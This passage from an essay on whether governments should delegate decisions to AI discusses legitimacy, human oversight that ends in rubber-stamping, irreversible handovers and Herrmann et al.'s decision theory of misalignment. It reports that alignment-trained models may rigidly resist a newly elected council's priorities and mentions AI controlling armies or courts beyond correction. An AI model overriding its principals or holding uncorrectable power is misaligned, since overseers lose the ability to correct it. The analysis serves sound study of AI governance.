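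Nebel also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's observation that oppressed people may adjust their wishes to what they can get, and even come to prefer their situation. Nebel agrees that such adjustment is often good for people, since it spares them disappointment, but denies that it makes the situation itself any better. To decide whether someone has good reason to prefer her situation, we have to look at the situation. A claimant who has stopped wanting a hearing because nobody has offered her one in ten years may be content, but that does not show that hearings were worthless.

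Officials can guard against this by deciding how they will judge the AI before they install it. In the invented office where 48 claims in 1,000 were still wrong after appeals, the government could announce in advance that it will restore the caseworkers if the AI leaves more than 48 wrong. Ten years later, people may well have grown used to 64 mistakes, but they could still compare that figure with the announced limit.

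## Whether the comparison justifies too much delegation

A city council could accept all five steps of the baseline argument and still not have enough reason to put an AI in charge of every rent. The strong version of the argument also needs the premise that no other objection is enough to rule out delegation, and some of the other objections are serious.

### Putting up with a process and obeying it

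The tenant has paid the going rent for twenty years, and step (4) treats this as accepting the market. The philosopher David Hume criticized a similar inference, that people consent to a state's authority by continuing to live in its territory. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship against his will, who stays aboard because the alternative is the sea, not because he has agreed to obey the captain. The tenant likewise pays because she needs somewhere to live.

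The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) replies that people can bind themselves even when the alternative is terrible, as they do when they buy health insurance. But it also describes a case in which silence isn't consent. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting and no member objects, the board has agreed to it, but the members' silence wouldn't bind them if a window washer made the same proposal, because he has no standing to ask. Similarly, a company that installs a rent-setting AI can't treat a lack of complaints as consent unless someone with authority over rents has approved the system.

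An authority also requires more of people than a market does. A doctor's diagnosis gives a patient a reason to believe something, while a speed limit is supposed to give drivers a reason to act, whatever they think of the limit. A market rent of $1,840 is more like the diagnosis, since it is evidence of what other people will pay. The tenant can offer $1,750, and the landlord can accept without either of them disobeying anyone, but the same bargain would break the law if the city's AI had set a binding rent of $1,840.

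A tenant who stops paying a market rent faces eviction because she has broken a lease that she signed and that courts enforce under laws a legislature passed. The authority to evict her comes from the lease and the law, not the market price. This contrast between markets and AI doesn't extend to bureaucracies, because officials issue orders. An AI that takes over a benefits office takes over work that already carried authority, so its supporters have to show that the authority should pass to the AI along with the work.

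### When people have reason to obey

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Raz asks how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer is that authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a person must be "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he accepts the authority's orders than if he relies on his own judgment.

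Suppose landlords replace 60 of every 100 dangerous boilers when they judge for themselves, and would replace 90 if they followed an AI inspector's orders. Following the orders would help them fulfill their existing duty to protect their tenants. A landlord who is a heating engineer and would catch 95 on her own has no such reason to obey. The AI's skill with boilers also gives it no authority over rents. On this account, an AI's authority can be limited to some people and some matters.

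In *The Service Conception*, Kirby (2017) identifies two more conditions in Raz's work. An authority must base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it commands. An AI that ordered landlords to replace safe boilers because its maker sells boilers would fail this condition. Acting correctly on the matter must also be more important than deciding for oneself, so an AI might have no authority over whom people marry even if it would choose better spouses than they do.

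Step (1) of the baseline argument compares the AI with the process it would replace, whereas Raz compares obeying an authority with using one's own judgment. An AI could set rents better than the market overall and still leave a particular tenant worse off than her own bargaining would. The two comparisons are more alike when people can achieve little alone. In a drought, a household can work out its fair share of water but can't ensure that its neighbors keep to theirs. The alternative to authority is then whatever process would otherwise ration the water, such as a rising price.

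Raz later added, in a passage Kirby quotes, that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". A company's assurance that its AI did well in secret tests would not meet this requirement, because landlords and tenants could not check it. Kirby argues that Raz's writings conflict on whether people must also believe that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticizes Raz's whole account because of its knowability requirement.

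Darwall's *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) makes a more basic objection, that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A financial planner might manage a family's money much better than the family does, but that alone doesn't entitle him to give them orders. If Darwall is right, a city needs more than good results to justify an AI's authority, even if everyone can verify those results.

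### Good results are not enough

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar says that someone has power over others if they can significantly affect those people's interests, options, beliefs or desires. He applies the term only to agents. Social structures help determine who has power over whom, but he prefers to describe their effects in other ways. So on his account a market that raises rents exercises no power, though writers who think markets dominate people would disagree. The people who run an AI that sets rents do exercise power, and the AI may too if it learns its own rules and acts too fast and too widely for anyone to control it effectively.

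Lazar argues that such power needs justifying in three respects, which he calls the "what", the "how" and the "who". Using power for good ends justifies it only in the first. The "how" requires fair procedure, so whoever holds the power should treat like cases alike, explain decisions, let people contest them, and face removal for persistent misconduct. The "who" requires that the right people hold the power. The more an institution matters in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them.

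Lazar's example of the "who" is contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. Phone apps seemed likely to work best when combined with manual tracing by health officials, but that could have created a central database of people's close contacts. Apple and Google controlled the technology the apps depended on, and they chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual tracing. Lazar sets aside whether this was the right balance. He objects that two companies made a choice that public health authorities in democracies should have made.

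Political philosophers have a similar dispute about states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes A. John Simmons's example of a state that annexes part of another country and then governs the people there well. Simmons thinks the state still has no right to rule them. His opponents reply that the example may seem wrong because real annexations bring injustice and violence. A company that quietly took control of a city's rents and set them fairly would raise the same doubt about its right to do so, even though it used no violence.

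In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher is concerned mainly with how decisions are made. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government organized around computer algorithms. He argues that a public procedure that issues coercive decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Increasing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when it improves results.

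Danaher gives the example of a type of Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is room. Unrelated products end up side by side, which wastes less space, but workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. They know what the system is for, but nobody could keep track of how it works. Danaher fears that public decisions could become like this. He thinks taxpayers should know more than that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders. They should be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses, though they need not understand every detail.

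Danaher's requirement applies to procedures that make binding public decisions. Nobody can trace how a market price arose, but the price doesn't bind anyone, so people can consistently tolerate an opaque market and reject an equally opaque AI that gives orders.

Danaher doubts that giving everyone a personal AI assistant would solve the problem. Chess players who team up with computers do best when they defer to the machine, so assistants might only make people more passive. This argument seems too pessimistic about appeals. A claimant who asks a chatbot why her claim was refused only has to find the mistake in her own case, not understand the whole system. A chatbot that reads the refusal letter and the rules with her could well help.

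### Somebody chose the system

A market has no one in charge who can be asked to reconsider a price. But when a city installs an AI to set rents, people propose it, vote for it, write its instructions and sign the contract. Tenants can complain to them, vote them out or sue. The baseline argument draws attention away from these people by comparing the AI's lack of a human decider with the market's.

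A defender of the argument might rightly reply that leaving rents to the market is also a decision, like declining gene editing. But people are more responsible for an outcome when they have more control over it. A council that leaves rents to the market may foresee that they will rise, but it doesn't choose the rent of each building. If the AI set the rents, the council could change any of them by rewriting an instruction.

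Some scholars think nobody is in charge of large computer systems. In a post for IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher discusses the claim that mass surveillance is "functionally agentless" because it involves too many people and systems for any individual to matter. He is not convinced, partly because an organization can count as an agent. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, also seemed to be nobody's decision until an inquiry obtained the documents.

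Responsibility may still be split between a city and its supplier. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls it "stacked delegation" when an organization hands judgment to an AI whose supplier has already limited what it will recommend. The organization can rewrite its own instructions but can't undo the supplier's training, so it may have to answer for priorities that it didn't choose and can't change.

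Park tested this with 20 scenarios in which a model had to recommend one of two options. He varied the circumstances to see whether the model would change its recommendation when it had a legitimate reason to. After alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model to fit chosen values, Meta's Llama changed its recommendations much less readily. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, but Park couldn't test them before alignment training, so the evidence for what made them rigid is indirect. Alignment training also changed whose interests came first when models ranked groups with competing interests.

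Some rigidity is useful, since a model that refuses to raise a protester's rent protects her from the mayor. But the same rigidity could stop a newly elected council from putting tenants' interests first, as it promised voters. The council would remain responsible for choosing the model's supplier, and it could have asked for a demonstration before signing.

### A person who approves everything

Many governments try to keep a person responsible for an algorithm's decisions by requiring someone to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely on its own, as European data protection law does. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, but only if a person meaningfully reviews any high-impact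 decision.

Green finds that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms in the way these policies require. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and when they discuss the evidence they usually express doubts, especially about people relying too much on an algorithm's advice. Green argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because they give a false sense of security that lets agencies adopt flawed systems with less scrutiny. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the junior employee who approved the decision.

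Suppose a reviewer has to review 240 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her two minutes for each. The AI gets 10% of them wrong, or 24, and she catches three. The office can truthfully say that a human reviewed every decision, even though she approved 21 mistakes that she had little chance of noticing.

This kind of oversight makes delegation look like advice. The AI settles almost every claim in practice, but the reviewer formally holds the decision authority, so nobody has to argue that the AI should have it. A government can reach the strong version's conclusion this way without defending it.

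The Wisconsin bail trial only partly supports Green's criticism. The algorithm's advice didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions, but the judge was far from approving it automatically. The criticism also applies only to people who check an algorithm as it decides, not to later appeals that bring in new evidence.

Green would replace this kind of oversight with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human checks it proposes will work. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved its case. This would partly answer Lazar's questions about how an agency uses power and who authorized it. Public review can become a formality too, but it would at least happen before the agency depended on the system.

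### Three successful tests and a worse service

An agency that tests an AI honestly before each handover can still end up with a worse service. In a hypothetical benefits office, staff interview claimants, decide claims and hear appeals, and 80 of every 100 claims end with the right result. The government proposes that an AI make the initial decisions. A trial shows that 82 claims would then end correctly, so the AI passes.

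The staff still do the interviews and hear the appeals. But they no longer decide claims, and gradually forget which facts matter. Their interviews miss more, and they overlook more mistakes on appeal. After a few years only 74 claims in 100 end correctly. The government now proposes that the AI do the interviews as well, and the AI passes again, with 76 against 74. The staff lose more skill, and the number of correct claims falls to 66. In a third trial the AI passes with 69 against 66, and it takes over appeals too.

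| Work handed to the AI | Right results without the handover | Right results with it | A few years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial decisions | 80 | 82 | 74 |
| Interviews | 74 | 76 | 66 |
| Appeals | 66 | 69 | |

The AI passed every test, but the service fell from 80 right results to 69. The three handovers added 7 in total, while the loss of skill between handovers removed 18. Each test appeared to follow step (1) because it compared the AI with what would happen without that handover, but it measured only the immediate effect. If the first trial had also covered the next few years, the AI would have failed, with 74 right results against 80 without the handover.

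By the second trial, though, 74 really was what the office would achieve without a further handover. An official choosing only between that and a further handover would have been right to approve the handover. To see the problem, she would have had to compare the proposal with retraining the staff, or with the 80 the office used to achieve.

Danaher warns that rule by algorithm can "sneak up on us" in a similar way. People adopt a system because it outperforms them, but over time they may lose sight of what made it better and keep deferring to it.

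The example assumes that staff lose skill quickly and that the AI doesn't improve, but neither has to be true. If a new model raised the result to 95, few claimants would want the old office back. An agency can find out which is happening by having staff handle a random tenth of claims from start to finish. Those staff would stay in practice, and their results would give the agency a current measure of how well people handle claims. This would cost money and might give some claimants a worse decision, so it makes most sense while the AI's advantage is still small or uncertain.

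### Powers that nobody can take back

The office could recover from these mistakes as long as it could take the work back. Its contract might let it cancel with a month's notice, but that would be of little use if no one in the office remembered how to assess a claim.

It can be worth paying to keep the ability to take work back from an AI. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of being worth $10 million a year to a government and a 20% chance of costing it $20 million a year. If the government hands over the work irreversibly for ten years, the average gain is $40 million. If it instead spends $1 million a year on keeping staff who are trained to take over, and can tell after one year whether the system works, the average gain rises to about $68 million, because a bad system does one year of damage instead of ten. But if the damage took ten years to show, the money spent on staff would be wasted.

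At least one AI developer has addressed the question for much larger powers. In the January 2026 version of *Claude's constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it considers granting them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power a substantially further step. It urges extreme caution about such decisions and wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. It also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including a decision by Anthropic to shut a model down or retrain it.

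Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may not always match the document. The document also can't stop a city from dismissing the staff who could replace an AI. A grant of power can become irrevocable without anyone choosing this, particularly if people gradually lose the economic and political influence needed to reverse it. And a company's promise about its own product doesn't settle Lazar's question of who should decide.

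Reversibility matters most when the power is large. If an AI permanently took over the timing of a city's traffic lights, a mistake would delay people by a few minutes a day. If it permanently controlled the army or the courts, people might be unable to correct its mistakes or to take back control if they had been wrong to trust it.

### What refusing costs

Defenders of delegation can reply that these safeguards take time and money, and that the delay harms other people. Suppose an AI could clear a backlog that has left 200 people without benefits of $500 a month each. A year of public review would keep $1.2 million from them. In medicine, delays can be fatal. A delay to the United Kingdom's national liver list, for example, might have meant more deaths among waiting patients.

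Danaher takes this reply seriously, so he rejects simply resisting algorithms. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and an algorithm that finds evaders helps pay for public services. He also discusses Tal Zarsky's suggestion that members of a privileged majority may prefer human officials because they can count on bias in their favor. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since algorithms can copy human biases. But it is a fair warning that a demand for human judgment may serve people who already benefit from it.

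Defenders can also say that many existing institutions would not meet the same demands. Few homeowners could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and Danaher concedes that people already rely on experts to interpret the decisions that affect them. Hardly anyone has explicitly consented to the state they live in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who require consent may have to conclude that no existing state is legitimate. If every government fails a standard, that standard can't help a city choose between two ways of setting rents.

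This reply defeats the demand that an AI be perfectly transparent or have everyone's consent, but not a comparison of how much transparency and consent each arrangement has. A central bank's governors publish reasons, serve limited terms and work under a law that a legislature can amend. An AI whose supplier keeps its training secret and whose contract runs for thirty years does worse on each count. Supporters who want AI compared with real institutions should include these features.

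Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls functionalist theories, a state may rule without consent when its rule is necessary for something morally urgent, such as keeping order. If an AI is the only way for an agency to clear its backlog and pay 200 people this winter, the AI has a similar claim to authority. That claim weakens if the agency could hire more staff, and it ends when the backlog is cleared. It therefore supports giving the AI temporary power over the backlog, not permanent control of the office.

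### Delegating everything and delegating something

Limits of this kind also have a mathematical justification. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that whether a person should let an agent decide for her depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach).

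In one of their examples, a box contains a loss of $5, a gain of $3 or a gain of $8, each equally likely. Alice can open it or leave it. On her own, she always opens it and makes $2 on average. Bob could decide for her, and he can rule out one of the wrong amounts first. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would raise her average to $2.33. But half the time he overvalues opening the box by $4, and half the time he undervalues it by $3. This bias cuts her average to $1.92, so she should decide for herself even though he knows more.

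Herrmann and colleagues then ask when Alice should be willing to let an agent decide for her, whatever the decision. If the two share the same values, she must trust its estimates completely, meaning that whenever she learns it expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she expects at least that amount too. If their values may differ, its preferences between any two options must also match hers once she knows what it believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues describe this as near-perfect alignment.

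Limited delegation requires much less. Suppose Alice thinks rain is as likely as not, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Her forecaster wants what she wants, but his forecasts are too timid. He says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. If the ticket costs 50 cents, he buys it only when it will rain, which earns her 25 cents on average, while her own choice would earn nothing on average. If it costs 90 cents, he refuses it even when it will rain, but so would she. Whatever the ticket costs, she does at least as well by leaving the choice to him as by choosing herself.

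A small change to the ticket reverses this. Suppose it costs 90 cents and is valid only on days when the forecaster says 60%, with a full refund on other days. The ticket can't lose money, so Alice would buy it and make 5 cents on average. The forecaster would still refuse it, because he thinks it has only a 60% chance of paying out. Delegating everything is much more demanding than delegating a particular kind of decision, because all possible decisions will include one like this, which depends on exactly the point where Alice and her agent differ.

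The proof assumes that Alice could face any such combination of options. It also assumes that both parties always choose what they expect to be best by their own values, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values and may break ties either way. Real people and AI systems are less consistent. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this inconsistency makes broad delegation even harder. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

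The result is also easy to overstate, because it concerns a person who wants never to do worse on any decision she might face. Someone could reasonably accept a few bad decisions in return for a better average, and Herrmann and colleagues give a separate method for judging that. In one of their examples, Alice can choose among three boxes and would earn 67 cents on average. An agent with the same judgment but access to two better boxes as well would average $1.90, so she should let it choose even if it charges her a dollar each time. But access to more options can also lead an agent into problems that Alice would never have faced, and then even a perfectly aligned agent might leave her worse off.

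For the city, this favors letting an AI set rents within stated limits over letting it do whatever it thinks best for housing. Officials can test it on a known kind of decision, but not on every decision that might arise. The calculations count only Alice's gains and losses, though, so a city relying on them would still have to consider procedure and who has the right to decide.

### When only the weak version holds

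The weak version, that people lose less control than critics say, requires much less than the strong one.

| Condition | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose the outcome before | Needed | Needed |
| People can take the power back in practice | Needed, or they also lose the chance of future control | Needed when the stakes are high |
| The AI does at least as well, including in later years | Not needed | Needed |
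| Someone entitled to grant the power has done so | Not needed | Needed |
| The people affected can learn the reasons and contest decisions | Not needed | Needed |
| The power covers only matters on which the AI has been tested | Not needed | Needed unless its values are almost perfectly aligned |

Suppose a company persuades a city's landlords to let its AI set all their rents for two years, after which they can set their own again. The council never votes on it, and tenants can't challenge a rent. The tenants have lost very little control over the general level of rents, because none of them had any and the market can return. So the weak version holds for the general level of rents, though each tenant has lost the chance to bargain over her own apartment. The strong version fails even if rents stay the same, because the company had no right to decide for the tenants and gave them no way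 to object.
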